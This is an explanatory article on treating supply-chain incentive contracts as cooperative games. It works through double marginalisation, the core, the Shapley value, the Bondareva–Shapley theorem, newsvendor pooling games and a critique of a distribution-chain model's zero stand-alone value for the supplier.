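# Supply-chain incentive contracts as cooperative games: when a coalition of all the firms is stable without outside enforcement

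## What does it mean to treat a supply chain as a cooperative game?

A supply chain is the sequence of firms that make a product and bring it to its buyers, from raw materials to the shop. Each firm has its own owners and usually sets its prices and orders to raise its own profit, so the chain as a whole often earns less than it could. Firms therefore write incentive contracts, which are agreements on prices and payments that make it worthwhile for each firm to do what is best for the chain and that divide the gain among them.

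Cooperative game theory studies how a group can divide what its members earn jointly. A cooperative game assigns every group of players the amount it could earn by acting together, and the analyst looks for divisions of the total under which no group could earn more on its own. Researchers in operations management, the field that studies production and inventory, have applied the idea to supply chains since the 1990s. When they find such a division, they commonly call the cooperation stable. Some readers conclude that the firms would keep to it without courts or any other outside enforcement, but whether that follows depends on what the model contains.

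### Why separate firms lose profit

Suppose a supply chain has one supplier and one retailer. The supplier makes a good at a cost of 2 per unit. The retailer's only cost is what it pays the supplier, and it can sell q units at a price of 10 − q each. The supplier sets a wholesale price w, and the retailer then decides how much to order.

The retailer's profit is (10 − q − w)q, which is largest when q = (10 − w)/2. The supplier can work this out too, so it sets w = 6, which maximises its own profit of (w − 2)(10 − w)/2. At that price the retailer orders 2 units and sells them at 8 each. The supplier earns (6 − 2) × 2 = 8 and the retailer earns (8 − 6) × 2 = 4, for a total of 12.

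A single firm that owned both businesses would maximise (10 − q − 2)q. It would sell 4 units at a price of 6 and earn 16. Under separate ownership, the two firms together earn a quarter less, and their customers pay 8 instead of 6.

Economists call this double marginalisation, because two firms each add a margin to the same product. Selling a third unit would raise the retailer's revenue from 16 to 21. The unit costs 2 to make, so the chain would gain 3. But the retailer has to pay 6 for it and would lose 1, so it stops at two. Krishnan and Winter (2012), in *The Economic Foundations of Supply Chain Contracting*, describe the problem as an externality between the firms: when a retailer raises its price and sells less, the supplier loses its margin on the lost sales, but the retailer ignores that loss when it sets its price.

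Linnemer (2022), in *Doubling Back on Double Marginalization*, traces the idea of double marginalization to Cournot and the engineer Charles Ellet. In 1838 Cournot analysed two monopolists selling the copper and the zinc that go into brass, and in 1839 Ellet found the same effect in tolls on successive stretches of a transport route. Most of the literature, including Cachon (2003) in *Supply Chain Coordination with Contracts*, credits the discovery to Spengler's *Vertical Integration and Antitrust Policy* (1950), but this earlier work makes that credit doubtful. The term did not appear in print until 1983.

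Cournot's two sellers set their prices simultaneously, whereas the supplier above moves first. If the supplier and the retailer also chose their margins at the same time, each would add 8/3, the retail price would be about 7.33, and each firm would earn about 7.1. A firm's profit without a joint agreement therefore depends on the rules of trade the modeller assumes.

Uncertain demand produces a similar loss even when the retail price is fixed. In the standard model, a seller called the newsvendor must choose its stock once, before it knows demand. If the wholesale price is above the supplier's cost, the newsvendor orders too little, because it bears the cost of unsold units while the supplier takes part of the margin on every unit ordered. Cachon shows that, under a wholesale price alone, the newsvendor orders the best quantity for the chain only if the supplier makes no profit. In numerical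 cases with different degrees of demand uncertainty, the chain earned between 74 and 79 per cent of the achievable profit, close to the 75 per cent in the example with certain demand.

### The main contracts

Under a *wholesale-price contract*, the retailer pays a fixed price per unit and nothing else. The contract is simple to run, and firms use it widely despite the loss.

Under a *buy-back contract*, the supplier also pays the retailer a set amount for each unit left over at the end of the season. The retailer risks less on each unit, so it orders more. The retailer does not have to send the goods back; the supplier can credit the retailer for them if it can check how many are left.

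In a *revenue-sharing contract*, the retailer pays the supplier a low price per unit plus a percentage of its revenue. *Supply Chain Coordination with Revenue-Sharing Contracts* (Cachon and Lariviere, 2005) describes how Blockbuster, a video-rental chain, used to pay about $65 for a tape and rent it out for about $3, so a tape made money only after 22 rentals. In 1998 the film studios cut the price to $8 in exchange for a share of the rental income, probably between 30 and 45 per cent. If Blockbuster had kept half of the income, a tape would have paid for itself after about six rentals, and the chain could afford to stock many more copies of a new film.

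A *fixed-fee contract*, which economists also call a two-part tariff, has a price per unit and a lump sum that does not depend on how much the retailer orders. Franchise agreements often take this form.

A contract is a *coordinating contract* if the choices firms make under it in their own interest also maximise the chain's total profit. These choices form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no firm can gain by changing its choice alone.

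### From the chain to a game

A cooperative game consists of a set of players N, here the firms, and a value function v. A coalition S is any group of firms, and its value v(S) is the largest total profit that those firms can earn together. The coalition of all the firms is called the grand coalition. In models that deal with costs, v(S) is the lowest total cost, and the inequalities below are reversed. Cachon and Netessine point out in *Game Theory in Supply Chain Analysis* that the value function specifies only how much profit a coalition can earn, not which actions produce it.

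The supplier and the retailer give a game with three values:

- v(supplier) = 8
- v(retailer) = 4
- v(both) = 16

The 16 is the integrated firm's profit. The 8 and the 4 are fallbacks chosen by the modeller, the profits from ordinary trade at a wholesale price of 6. A supplier with no retailer and no other way to sell would earn nothing, as would a retailer with no goods. With zeros in place of 8 and 4, many more ways of dividing the 16 would be acceptable. Cachon has a related reservation about models that give each firm a fixed minimum profit, because a firm's opportunities outside a relationship often depend on what happens inside it.

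Most supply-chain models also assume *transferable utility*, which means that firms can transfer profit by paying each other. The members of a group can then divide their total profit however they like, so the total is enough to describe what the group can achieve. The assumption is usually harmless for firms that deal in money, though *Coordinating Contracts in SCM* (Hezarkhani and Kubiak, 2010) notes that the law sometimes forbids such side payments.

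The game is *superadditive*, which means that two separate groups never lose total value by merging. In symbols, v(S ∪ T) ≥ v(S) + v(T) whenever S and T have no member in common. Only one merger is possible here, and 16 is more than 8 + 4. The difference of 4 is the gain for the firms to divide.

### The core as a line segment

The *core* is the set of divisions of v(N) that give every group S at least v(S). Write x for the supplier's profit and y for the retailer's. A core division must satisfy

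x + y = 16, x ≥ 8, y ≥ 4.

So the supplier gets something between 8 and 12, and the retailer gets the rest. On a graph with x on one axis and y on the other, the core is the straight segment from (8, 8) to (12, 4). Laid flat, with each column adding up to 16, it looks like this:

```
Supplier    8 ------- 9 ------- 10 ------- 11 ------- 12
Retailer    8 ------- 7 -------  6 -------  5 -------  4
```

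The retailer takes the whole gain of 4 at the left end, and the supplier takes it at the right end. Beyond either end, one firm would earn less than its fallback and would do better to refuse.

A fixed-fee contract can produce every division on the segment. Suppose the supplier sells at cost, w = 2, and charges a fee F. The retailer's profit is then (10 − q − 2)q − F. Since F does not vary with q, the retailer maximises the same expression as the integrated firm and orders 4 units. It earns 16 before paying the fee, and the fee is the supplier's only profit, so the division is (F, 16 − F). Raising F from 8 to 12 moves the division from the left end of the segment to the right end.

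One reason firms use more elaborate contracts is that this remedy can fail. Krishnan and Winter explain that the fee in effect sells the whole venture to the retailer. When demand is uncertain, a retailer with little capital may be unable to promise a large enough fee, and a retailer that dislikes risk may be unwilling to, because it would carry all of the risk. The remedy can also fail when sales depend on the supplier's own efforts, such as product quality or advertising. A supplier that has already collected its fee and sells at cost earns nothing from an extra sale, so it has no reason to make the effort.

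The core allows any fee from 8 to 12. The firms settle on one by bargaining, which most models of this kind leave out.

### Rules that pick a single division

Two rules from cooperative game theory each select one division. The *Shapley value* pays each firm its average marginal contribution over all the orders in which the firms could join. A firm's marginal contribution to a group is the amount by which the group's value falls when that firm leaves. If the supplier joins first it brings 8; if it joins after the retailer it brings 16 − 4 = 12. The average is 10, which leaves 6 for the retailer. For any number of firms, the payment to firm i is

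φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (|N| − |S| − 1)! / |N|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over all the groups S that do not include i, and |S| is the number of firms in S. The fraction is the probability that exactly the firms in S have joined before i, when every order is equally likely.

The *nucleolus* is the division that makes the smallest gain of any group as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on. A group's gain is what its members receive minus what they could earn without the other firms. In the example, the nucleolus is again (10, 6), which gives each firm 2 more than its fallback. Any other division would leave one firm with a gain of less than 2.

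With two firms the rules always agree, but with three they can disagree. Suppose a supplier has one unit, which it can sell only through retailer A or retailer B, and either retailer could earn 6 from it. Any group containing the supplier and at least one retailer has a value of 6, and every other group has a value of 0. The supplier adds 6 unless it joins first, so its Shapley value is 4. Each retailer adds 6 only when it joins second, right after the supplier, which happens in one order out of six, so each gets 1. But then the supplier and retailer A get 5 together, when they could get 6 without retailer B.

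The Shapley value therefore lies outside the core. The only division in the core gives the supplier all 6, because if one retailer were paid anything, the supplier and the other retailer could leave and split that amount between themselves. The nucleolus is this same division, since it always lies in the core when the core is not empty. Some people will find the Shapley value fairer to the retailers. Cachon and Netessine accept that it appeals as a fair division but warn that a division outside the core may poorly predict what the firms will do.

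### Coordination and stability

Two properties of a contract are easily confused. The first is that the firms take the actions that maximise joint profit, and the second is that no group of firms wants to leave. A contract can have either property without the other.

Suppose the supplier sells at cost and charges a fee of 14. A retailer that signed would still order 4 units, so the contract coordinates the chain. But the retailer would keep a profit of only 2, less than the 4 it can earn from ordinary trade, so it will not sign. Now suppose the wholesale price is 4 and the fee is 3. The retailer orders 3 units, and the supplier ends up with 9 and the retailer with 6. Both are better off than under ordinary trade, but this division is not in the core either, because their joint profit of 15 is 1 less than they could earn together.

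Different branches of game theory deal with the two questions. Meca and Timmer explain in *Supply Chain Collaboration* that non-cooperative models cover each firm's own choices and whether these lead to the best outcome for the chain. Cooperative models assume that a coalition will somehow coordinate its actions once it forms, and focus on how to share the proceeds. Cooperative game theorists conventionally assume that the players can make binding agreements, which either cannot be broken or will be enforced by someone else.

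When there are only two firms, a coordinating contract that can divide the profit in any proportion can always be set so that both accept it, as long as their fallbacks add up to no more than the joint profit. Hezarkhani and Kubiak observe that this may not hold with more than two firms, because the contract must also remove the incentive for some of them to form a smaller group. Satisfying each firm individually is then not enough, as with the two retailers competing for one unit, and it takes a separate test to tell whether any division satisfies every group at once.

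### How the approach reached supply-chain research

Cooperative games date from von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1944 book, and the core and the Shapley value both date from 1953. Supply-chain researchers took them up decades later. In a 2004 survey, Cachon and Netessine thought the first application was probably a 1994 paper by Wang and Parlar, who studied three newsvendors first as rivals and then as partners, with and without side payments. Around 2000, several groups of researchers studied retailers who pool their stock, so that one shop's surplus can cover another's shortage, and asked whether the savings could be divided stably. Cachon and Netessine still found such work scarce in 2004, though growing, and knew of only one supply-chain paper that discussed the Shapley value.

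The vocabulary of cooperative games soon became standard in supply-chain research. *Game theoretic applications in supply chain management*, a 2005 review of more than 130 papers, introduced the core, the Shapley value and the nucleolus among its basic concepts. Nagarajan and Sosic (2008) organised their survey, *Game-theoretic analysis of cooperation among supply chain agents*, around how firms divide profit and whether coalitions are stable. They included models in which firms look several moves ahead before deciding whether to leave.

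Meca and Timmer, also writing in 2008, found a steady stream of papers on retailers who pool their inventories, but reported that cooperative games between suppliers and retailers were "hardly studied". Research on contracts did focus on relations between upstream and downstream firms, but most of it, according to Hezarkhani and Kubiak, dealt with only one of each. In a chain of two firms, no group larger than a single firm can break away.

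## When does a division exist that no group of firms can improve on?

With three or more firms, the groups that could break away overlap, and it may be impossible to satisfy all of them at once even if cooperation is profitable.

Suppose that three firms earn nothing alone, any two of them can earn 80 together, and all three can earn 100. The game is superadditive, since a second firm adds 80 and a third adds 20. But however the three firms divide the 100, some pair can earn more by leaving. If the firms split it equally, any two of them receive about 67 and could get 80 on their own. If two firms take 40 each and leave 20 for the third, the third can form a pair with one of them, pay it 45, and keep 35.

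The core requires x₁ + x₂ ≥ 80, x₁ + x₃ ≥ 80 and x₂ + x₃ ≥ 80. Each firm appears in two of these inequalities, so adding them gives 2(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) ≥ 240. The firms would need 120 to satisfy every pair, but they have only 100, so the core is empty. Superadditivity does not rule out an empty core because it applies only to groups with no member in common.

### The Bondareva–Shapley theorem

If firms could split their time between groups, and a group working half the time earned half its value, each of the three firms could spend half its time with each of the other two. All three pairs would then work half the time and earn 40 each, for a total of 120, which is also the total the firms would need to satisfy every pair.

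*Balancing weights* make the idea precise. They give each group S a number λ(S) between 0 and 1, the share of the time for which it operates, so that every firm's time is exactly used up:

Σ λ(S) = 1 for each firm i, where the sum runs over the groups S that include i.

A game is *balanced* if no choice of balancing weights yields more than the grand coalition earns:

Σ λ(S) v(S) ≤ v(N).

According to the Bondareva–Shapley theorem, the core is non-empty if and only if the game is balanced. Olga Bondareva published the result in 1963, and Lloyd Shapley published it independently in 1967. The weights are used only to add up the claims of overlapping groups, so the firms don't actually have to be able to work part-time. Martínez Mori and Toriello (2025), in *Linear Production Games with Non-transferable Utilities*, note that the weights generalise the ordinary split of players into separate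 groups, where each group has a weight of 1.

One half of the proof shows that a game with a core division is balanced. A core division pays every group S at least v(S), so if we multiply each group's payment by λ(S) and add up the results, the sum is at least Σ λ(S) v(S). The weights on each firm's payment total 1, so the sum also equals v(N). Hence v(N) ≥ Σ λ(S) v(S), and the game is balanced.

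The other half uses linear programming, the theory of maximising or minimising a weighted sum subject to linear limits. Every linear programme has a partner called its dual, and when both problems have solutions, their optimal values are equal. Here one problem is to find the smallest total payment that gives every group at least its value, and its dual is to find the balancing weights that make Σ λ(S) v(S) as large as possible. If the game is balanced, that largest sum is no more than v(N), so v(N) is enough to give every group at least its value. *On Scarf's theorem for Generalized Cooperative Games* (2025) attributes this proof to Bondareva and a different one, based on convex cones, to Shapley. In the example both optimal values are 120, so an outside subsidy of 20 would be just enough to make a stable division possible.

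There are infinitely many balancing weights, but only some of them need checking. *Combinatorics on Social Configurations* (2024) explains that it is enough to look at minimal balanced collections, which are sets of groups that would no longer have balancing weights if any group were missing. For three firms in a superadditive game, this leaves a single test:

v(1,2) + v(1,3) + v(2,3) ≤ 2v(N).

The example fails it, since 240 is more than 200. If the three firms could earn 120 or more together, it would pass.

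### Retailers who pool their stock

The best-studied application in supply chains is stock sharing among retailers. *A Stochastic Programming Duality Approach to Inventory Centralization Games* (Chen and Zhang, 2006) mentions Okuma America, a machine-tool maker with 46 distributors in North and South America. A distributor that lacks an item can find it elsewhere in the network and arrange an exchange electronically.

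In a *newsvendor game*, the players are retailers who sell the same product. A group of retailers places one order before it knows demand and uses it to serve all its members' customers. In the basic model, all retailers pay the same unit cost and charge the same price, and moving stock between them is free.

Suppose there are three retailers, the price is 3 and the unit cost is 1. Each retailer's demand is either 0 or 10 with equal chance, independently of the others, and unsold units are worthless. A retailer on its own does best to order 10. It sells them half of the time, so its expected revenue is 15 and its expected profit is 5. Larger groups do better:

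| Retailers in the group | Best order | Expected sales | Expected profit | Profit per retailer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 10 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 6.25 |
| 3 | 20 | 13.75 | 21.25 | 7.08 |

Two retailers together order no more stock than one would alone, but they sell it three-quarters of the time instead of half.

If the three retailers split 21.25 equally, each gets about 7.08. That is more than the 5 it could earn alone, and any two retailers get about 14.17, more than the 12.5 they could earn as a pair. The equal split is therefore in the core, as are many other divisions, such as 5, 7.5 and 8.75. No retailer can get more than 8.75 in a core division, because the other two would then have less than 12.5 between them.

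The game also passes the part-time test. Three pairs at half time earn 3 × 6.25 = 18.75, which is less than 21.25.

### Why pooling games always have a core

The same conclusion holds for any number of retailers and any pattern of demand. Let p be the price, c the unit cost, q the order and d the demand. The profit is

π(q, d) = p min(q, d) − cq.

This function has two useful properties. If the order and the demand both double, profit doubles, and the same is true of any other change of scale. The function is also concave: the average of two situations earns at least the average of their profits, because stock left over in one can serve customers who would go without in the other. Together, these properties imply that for any weights

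π(Σ λ(S)q(S), Σ λ(S)d(S)) ≥ Σ λ(S) π(q(S), d(S)).

Let q(S) be the best order for group S and d(S) the total demand of its members, and choose any balancing weights λ(S). Each retailer's weights add up to 1, so Σ λ(S)d(S) is the total demand of all the retailers. The left side is then the profit the grand coalition would make if it ordered Σ λ(S)q(S), the weighted sum of the groups' best orders. The inequality holds whatever the demand, so it also holds for expected profits. The grand coalition would therefore earn at least Σ λ(S)v(S) on average by ordering this amount. Its own best order earns at least as much, so v(N) ≥ Σ λ(S)v(S). The game is balanced, and by the Bondareva–Shapley theorem its core is non-empty.

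In the example, each pair orders 10. Weighting each order by one half gives a combined order of 15, which would earn the three retailers 18.75, equal to the weighted sum. Ordering 20 would earn them 21.25.

Hartman, Dror and Shaked (2000), in *Cores of Inventory Centralization Games*, proved that the core is non-empty when demands have symmetric distributions or are jointly normal. The general case remained an open conjecture until Müller, Scarsini and Shaked (2002), in *The newsvendor game has a non-empty core*, proved it for all joint distributions of demand. Slikker and colleagues found the same result independently.

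Later papers relaxed the assumptions that retailers are alike and that stock moves for free. *Cooperation between Multiple Newsvendors with Warehouses* (Özen, Fransoo and colleagues, 2004) lets retailers have different prices and draw on shared warehouses, with transport costs that depend on the route. The core is still non-empty. Chen and Zhang allowed for suppliers who charge less per unit on larger orders. The proof above does not cover this case, because half an order then costs more than half as much, but Chen and Zhang showed that the basic newsvendor game still has a non-empty core.

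All of these results take the values v(S) as given, but finding them can be difficult. In *Robust Newsvendor Games with Ambiguity in Demand Distributions*, Doan and Nguyen (2014) point out that retailers usually collect sales data separately before they join a coalition. The gain from pooling depends on how their demands move together, which separate records may not show. If all three retailers in the example always had the same demand, pooling would gain them nothing. The values are also expected profits, so a core division sets what each firm receives on average, and the firms agree to it before anyone knows the actual demand.

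### Using prices to find a core division

The Bondareva–Shapley theorem shows that a division exists but gives no practical way to find one. In 1975 Guillermo Owen described a large class of games in which a set of prices gives such a division. In a *linear production game*, each firm owns certain resources. A group combines its members' resources and makes whatever products earn the most. Every group has access to the same production methods and sells its products at the same prices, and doubling the inputs doubles the output.

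Suppose a cabinet takes 2 units of steel and 1 hour of machine time and sells for 5, while a rack takes 1 unit of steel and 2 hours and sells for 4. Firm A has 9 units of steel, firm B has 9 hours of machine time, and firm C has 3 of each. Together they have 12 of each, and their best plan is to make 4 cabinets and 4 racks, which sell for 36 in total.

The dual problem is to put prices on steel and machine time. The prices must be high enough that no product sells for more than its inputs are worth, and subject to that, the total value of the resources should be as low as possible. With s for the price of steel and m for the price of an hour, the task is to

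minimise 12s + 12m, subject to 2s + m ≥ 5 and s + 2m ≥ 4.

The solution is s = 2 and m = 1. If each firm receives the value of its resources at these prices, A gets 18, B gets 9 and C gets 9.

These payments add up to 36, because the two problems have the same optimal value. No group can do better by leaving, because the limits on the prices are the same for every group. If A and C leave, they take 12 units of steel and 3 hours, which are worth 27 at these prices. No product sells for more than its inputs are worth, so A and C cannot earn more than 27, and they would actually earn 15. The same reasoning applies to any group in any linear production game, so one calculation for the grand coalition replaces a separate check of every smaller group.

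The prices do not usually give all the core divisions. In this example C must get exactly 9, because it can earn 9 alone and A and B can earn the other 27 without it. A could get anything from 6 to 24, with B taking the rest of the 27, but the prices give only the division in which A gets 18. In some other games the prices give the whole core. *LP-Duality Theory and the Cores of Games* (2023) describes Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik's proof of this for the assignment game, which pairs each seller with at most one buyer.

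*From Individual to Shared Ownership* (Yu, Araldo and colleagues, 2026) uses Owen's method to divide the gains from shared infrastructure. In its case study, three data-centre operators build a solar plant that lasts 20 years. The plant's electricity is worth more when it replaces grid power than when the operators sell it, so the resource each operator contributes is its demand in each hour. The dual price for an hour is the gain from one more unit of demand in that hour. Each operator receives its demand multiplied by this price, summed over all hours.

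With a government subsidy, the operators' joint gain over buying all their power from the grid is $30.113 million. The prices divide it into $10.954 million, $10.698 million and $8.461 million, which is a core division. But if each operator built its own plant, their gains would add up to $30.102 million. Cooperation therefore adds only $11,000 over the whole 20 years, and the cost of drawing up a joint contract could easily exceed that. The added gain is small because, in the model, capacity costs the same per kilowatt whatever the size of the plant. The operators benefit from cooperating only because they need power at different times, and Yu and colleagues note that the operators' demand patterns do not differ much.

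Chen and Zhang extended the method to retailers who pool stock. Here a retailer's resource is its customers, and the price of an extra customer depends on total demand. In the pooling example, the three retailers order 20 units. If total demand is 0 or 10, there is stock to spare, and one more customer would bring in 3. If it is 30, there is nothing left to sell, so another customer is worth nothing. When demand is exactly 20, the price is 4/3 per customer. The remaining 5/3 of the sale goes to the unit of stock, which makes the stock worth exactly what it cost on average: 3/8 × 5/3 + 1/8 × 3 = 1. Paying for customers at these prices distributes

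3/8 × 10 × 3 + 3/8 × 20 × 4/3 = 21.25,

and since the retailers are alike, each gets about 7.08, as in the equal split.

When retailers differ, the division can be lopsided. In one of Chen and Zhang's examples, two retailers have expected costs of 16 and 20.2 if they act alone and 32.6 in total if they pool. Under the dual prices, they pay 12.4 and 20.2, so the first retailer gets the entire saving of 3.6. This division is in the core because neither retailer pays more than it would alone, but the second gains nothing by joining.

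Firms that have negotiated their own division may also struggle to check whether it is in the core. Twenty retailers can form more than a million smaller groups, and any of them might do better on its own. Chen and Zhang proved that this check is NP-hard even for simple newsvendor games, so no known method is fast in every case. Calculating one core division can therefore be much easier than testing a division that somebody else proposes.

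### Convex games

A game is *convex* if a firm adds at least as much to a larger group as to a smaller one inside it. Ray, in *Convex Games are Balanced*, writes the condition as

v(S ∪ T) ≥ v(S) + v(T) − v(S ∩ T) for every pair of groups S and T.

If S and T have no member in common, this is the condition for superadditivity. Convexity requires it to hold for overlapping groups too. The 0/80/100 game fails this condition for overlapping groups, and so is not convex, because the second firm to join adds 80 but the third adds only 20.

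In a convex game, if the firms join one at a time, in any order, paying each firm what it adds when it joins gives a core division. No group S can do better by leaving. If only the members of S joined, in the same order, each would join a group no larger than before and, by convexity, would add no more than it is now paid. The amounts they would add sum to v(S), so S already receives at least v(S).

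The Shapley value is the average of these divisions over all possible orders, and an average of core divisions is also in the core. The Shapley value of a convex game is therefore always in the core, unlike in the earlier case of one supplier and two retailers. Shapley (1965), in *Notes on N-Person Games VII*, showed that it lies at the centre of gravity of the core's corner points.

A game can have a non-empty core without being convex. The pooling example with three retailers is convex because each retailer that joins adds more expected profit than the one before, first 5, then 7.5, then 8.75. If a fourth identical retailer joins, the best order stays at 20 and expected profit rises to 28.75. That is an increase of only 7.5, so the game is no longer convex. Its core is still non-empty, as it must be for any pooling game. An equal split gives each retailer about 7.19, more than the profit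 per retailer in any smaller group.

*Population Monotonicity in Newsvendor Games* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2019) proved that newsvendor games are convex when the demands are independent and have continuous, log-concave distributions. A distribution is log-concave if the logarithm of its density is concave, as with the normal, exponential and uniform distributions. The result does not carry over to demand that comes in whole units. In one of the paper's examples, three retailers each sell either one unit or none. Under the Shapley value, the second and third retailers pay a total of 0.2514, but they would pay only 0.25 if they left together. An analyst who recommended the Shapley value here without checking for convexity would give them a reason to leave.

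### Adding more retailers

A division in the core gives no group of firms a reason to leave the coalition, but the existing members may still not want to let another firm in. Chen and colleagues give the example of Ocean Spray, a cooperative that grew from three cranberry growers in 1930 to more than 700 members. If each admission needs everyone's consent, a new member must not make any existing member worse off.

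In a convex game, the profit can always be divided so that no firm already in the group loses when another joins. Chen and colleagues proved that dual prices also achieve this when demands are independent and log-concave, even if demand comes in whole units and the game is not convex. They also found a case where dual prices fail. One retailer bears an expected cost of 0.05 when it pools with a second, but 0.0625 once a third joins. The first retailer would therefore oppose letting the third in, even though the division among all three is in the core.

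The range of core divisions may also narrow as the number of retailers grows. In the pooling example, a retailer can get from 5 to 8.75 when there are three retailers, but only from 6.25 to 7.5 when there are four. Any three of the four can earn 21.25 on their own, which leaves at most 7.5 for the fourth. The range does not narrow steadily, since with five retailers one of them could get as much as 9.69. But Montrucchio and Scarsini (2005), in *Large Newsvendor Games*, proved that with a continuum of retailers, each too small to affect total demand, the core is a single point. For a particular class of demands, they also showed how the core shrinks to that point as retailers join. According to Chen and colleagues, that point is the division given by the dual prices.

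The core can also contain only one division when there are few retailers. If the unit cost in the pooling example is 1.5 instead of 1, one retailer alone earns nothing, two together earn 7.5 and three earn 11.25. If each of the three pairs operated half the time, they would earn 3 × 3.75 = 11.25 in total, the same as the grand coalition. The only core division therefore gives each retailer 3.75, and every pair gets what it could earn by leaving. The theorem on pooling still holds, but the model leaves out the cost of running a pool, and the core would be empty if a pool of three cost more than one and a half times as much to run as a pool of two.

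## What has been proved about chains that include suppliers, manufacturers and retailers?

In the pooling games, only retailers are players, and the supplier appears as a unit cost. A claim that the whole chain is stable has to cover the supplier too. Researchers have built several models that include the supplier as a player and proved that their cores are non-empty. Many of the proofs are short and use an allocation that gives one side of the chain nothing.

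### One supplier and several retailers

Guardiola, Meca and Timmer (2024), in *Cooperation and profit allocation in distribution chains*, study a model, first published in a journal in 2007, in which a supplier sells one product to several retailers through a warehouse. Each retailer sells in its own market, at a unit price that falls as it sells more. The supplier makes the product at a constant cost of c per unit and charges a wholesale price w(q) that is always above c but falls as the order q grows.

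The firms can cooperate in two ways. Retailers can combine their orders to get a larger discount, and the supplier won't notice, because the warehouse passes on the quantities without the retailers' names. Retailers can also cooperate with the supplier itself. The values of the groups are as follows:

- A group of retailers without the supplier pays the wholesale price for its combined order. Its value is the largest joint profit it can make that way.
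- A group S of retailers with the supplier has the value max Σ (pᵢ(qᵢ) − c)qᵢ, where the sum runs over the retailers in S and pᵢ(qᵢ) is the price at which retailer i can sell qᵢ units. The wholesale price drops out because it only moves money within the group.
- The supplier alone has a value of 0.

In one of the paper's examples, the unit cost is 2, retailer 1 can sell q units at 7 − q each, and retailer 2 can sell q units at 8 − q each. The wholesale price is 5 for orders of up to one unit and 2 + 3/q for larger ones. An order of q > 1 units therefore costs 2q + 3, the production cost plus a flat charge of 3.

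If retailer 1 orders q units alone, it earns (7 − q)q − 2q − 3. Its profit is highest at 2.5 units, where it earns 3.25. Retailer 2, ordering alone, buys 3 units and earns 6. If they combine their orders, they pay the flat charge of 3 only once and earn 12.25 together. If the supplier joins them, the charge is no longer part of the calculation.

| Group | Value |
|---|---|
| Supplier | 0 |
| Retailer 1 | 3.25 |
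| Retailer 2 | 6 |
| Supplier and retailer 1 | 6.25 |
| Supplier and retailer 2 | 9 |
| Retailers 1 and 2 | 12.25 |
| All three | 15.25 |

In a core division, the two retailers must get at least 12.25 between them. That leaves at most 3 for the supplier.

### The proof and the proposed division

Because the markets are separate and the unit cost is constant, the whole chain's profit is the sum of what the supplier could earn with each retailer (6.25 + 9 = 15.25). Guardiola and colleagues use this to prove that the core is never empty. They show that it always contains the division that gives each retailer the entire profit from its own market and the supplier nothing. In the example, this division is (0, 6.25, 9), with the supplier first.

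No group of firms can earn more by leaving. Retailers who left without the supplier would have to pay more than cost for their goods. A group that included the supplier would earn exactly what its members already receive.

Guardiola and colleagues call this the altruistic allocation. They consider it unfair because the chain can't reach its highest profit without the supplier, so they propose another division, the *minimal-gain-per-capita* solution. For each group of retailers, they take the profit the supplier would add by joining and divide it by the number of retailers. Every retailer then gives the supplier the smallest of these figures, β.

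In the example, the supplier adds 3 to retailer 1, 3 to retailer 2, and 3 to the pair. Dividing each amount by the number of retailers gives 3, 3 and 1.5, and β is the smallest of these, 1.5. Each retailer pays the supplier β, so the supplier gets 3 and the retailers get 4.75 and 7.5. This method always gives a division in the core, because no group of retailers pays the supplier more than the supplier would add to that group. The Shapley value here, (2, 5.25, 8), is also in the core, but in another of the paper's examples the Shapley value is outside it.

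Guardiola and colleagues also prove that this is the only rule with all four of the following properties. It distributes the whole profit. It gives every group of retailers at least what the group could earn without the supplier. The amount each retailer gives up equals the supplier's contribution per head to some group of retailers. The difference between two retailers' payments equals the difference between the profits from their markets.

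They conclude from the existence of core divisions that "the companies in a distribution chain are willing to cooperate". The example includes everything needed to check this directly by calculating what each firm earns if nobody cooperates.

### What the supplier earns from ordinary trade

When the two retailers order separately, each pays the supplier a flat charge of 3 on top of what the goods cost to make. The supplier earns 6, and the retailers earn 3.25 and 6. The total is 15.25, the same as under full cooperation, because the flat charge doesn't change the retailers' orders and they already choose the best quantities for the chain.

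In this example, cooperation therefore moves profit from the supplier to the retailers without increasing the total. The supplier gets at most 3 under every core division, half of what it earns when the retailers order separately, so a supplier that could keep the separate orders would reject every such division. If the retailers had already merged their orders, the supplier would be earning 3, so it would lose nothing under the minimal-gain-per-capita division but would still lose under the altruistic one.

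This doesn't show in the game because the supplier's stand-alone value is set to zero. The retailers can earn 12.25 without the supplier's cooperation, but only by buying 5.5 units from the supplier, which makes 3 on the sale. Zero would be right if the supplier sold nothing outside the coalition, but then the retailers would have nothing to sell and couldn't earn 12.25.

Guardiola and colleagues explain the supplier's value of zero by saying that the game concentrates on revenue from consumers, so its values can be read as "zero-normalised" with respect to the supplier. Zero-normalising a game for one player normally means subtracting that player's stand-alone profit from the value of every group that includes it. If the supplier's stand-alone profit is 6, this would reduce the value of the whole chain from 15.25 to 9.25, but they leave it at 15.25. The explanation does not justify the zero,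 because the supplier's earnings from trade are left out of its own value but still counted in the value of every larger group that includes it.

There are two ways to treat both sides of the market alike. One is to assume that all trade stops when cooperation fails, perhaps because the supplier refuses to sell, so the retailers earn nothing without the supplier. In the core, retailer 1 can then get from 0 to 6.25 and retailer 2 from 0 to 9, and the supplier gets the rest, which could be the whole 15.25.

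The other is to assume that firms outside a coalition go on trading at the listed prices. If the supplier and retailer 1 leave together, they earn 6.25 in retailer 1's market and another 3 from selling to retailer 2, for a total of 9.25. In the same way, the supplier and retailer 2 can earn 12. Retailer 2 can then get at most 15.25 − 9.25 = 6 in a core division, and retailer 1 at most 15.25 − 12 = 3.25. The core is empty because the two retailers would get at most 9.25 together, but they can earn 12.25 by merging their orders.

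| Assumption about trade outside the coalition | Supplier's payment in the core |
|---|---|
| Retailers can buy, but the supplier's profit on the sale does not count | 0 to 3 |
| Nobody trades | 0 to 15.25 |
| Everyone trades at the listed prices | No core division exists |

Guardiola and colleagues also try a price list that leaves the core non-empty, with a wholesale price of 4.5 + 0.5/q for orders above one unit. Each extra unit costs a retailer 4.5 instead of 2, so the retailers order only 1.25 and 1.75 units. With separate orders, the supplier earns 8.5 and the chain earns 12.125, so full cooperation adds 3.125. The minimal-gain-per-capita division pays the supplier 10.375 and the retailers 1.0625 and 3.8125. This division is still in the core when the supplier's outside sales count, and no firm earns less than it would from ordinary trade. The altruistic allocation is not in that core,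 because the supplier would lose the 8.5 it earns from separate orders.

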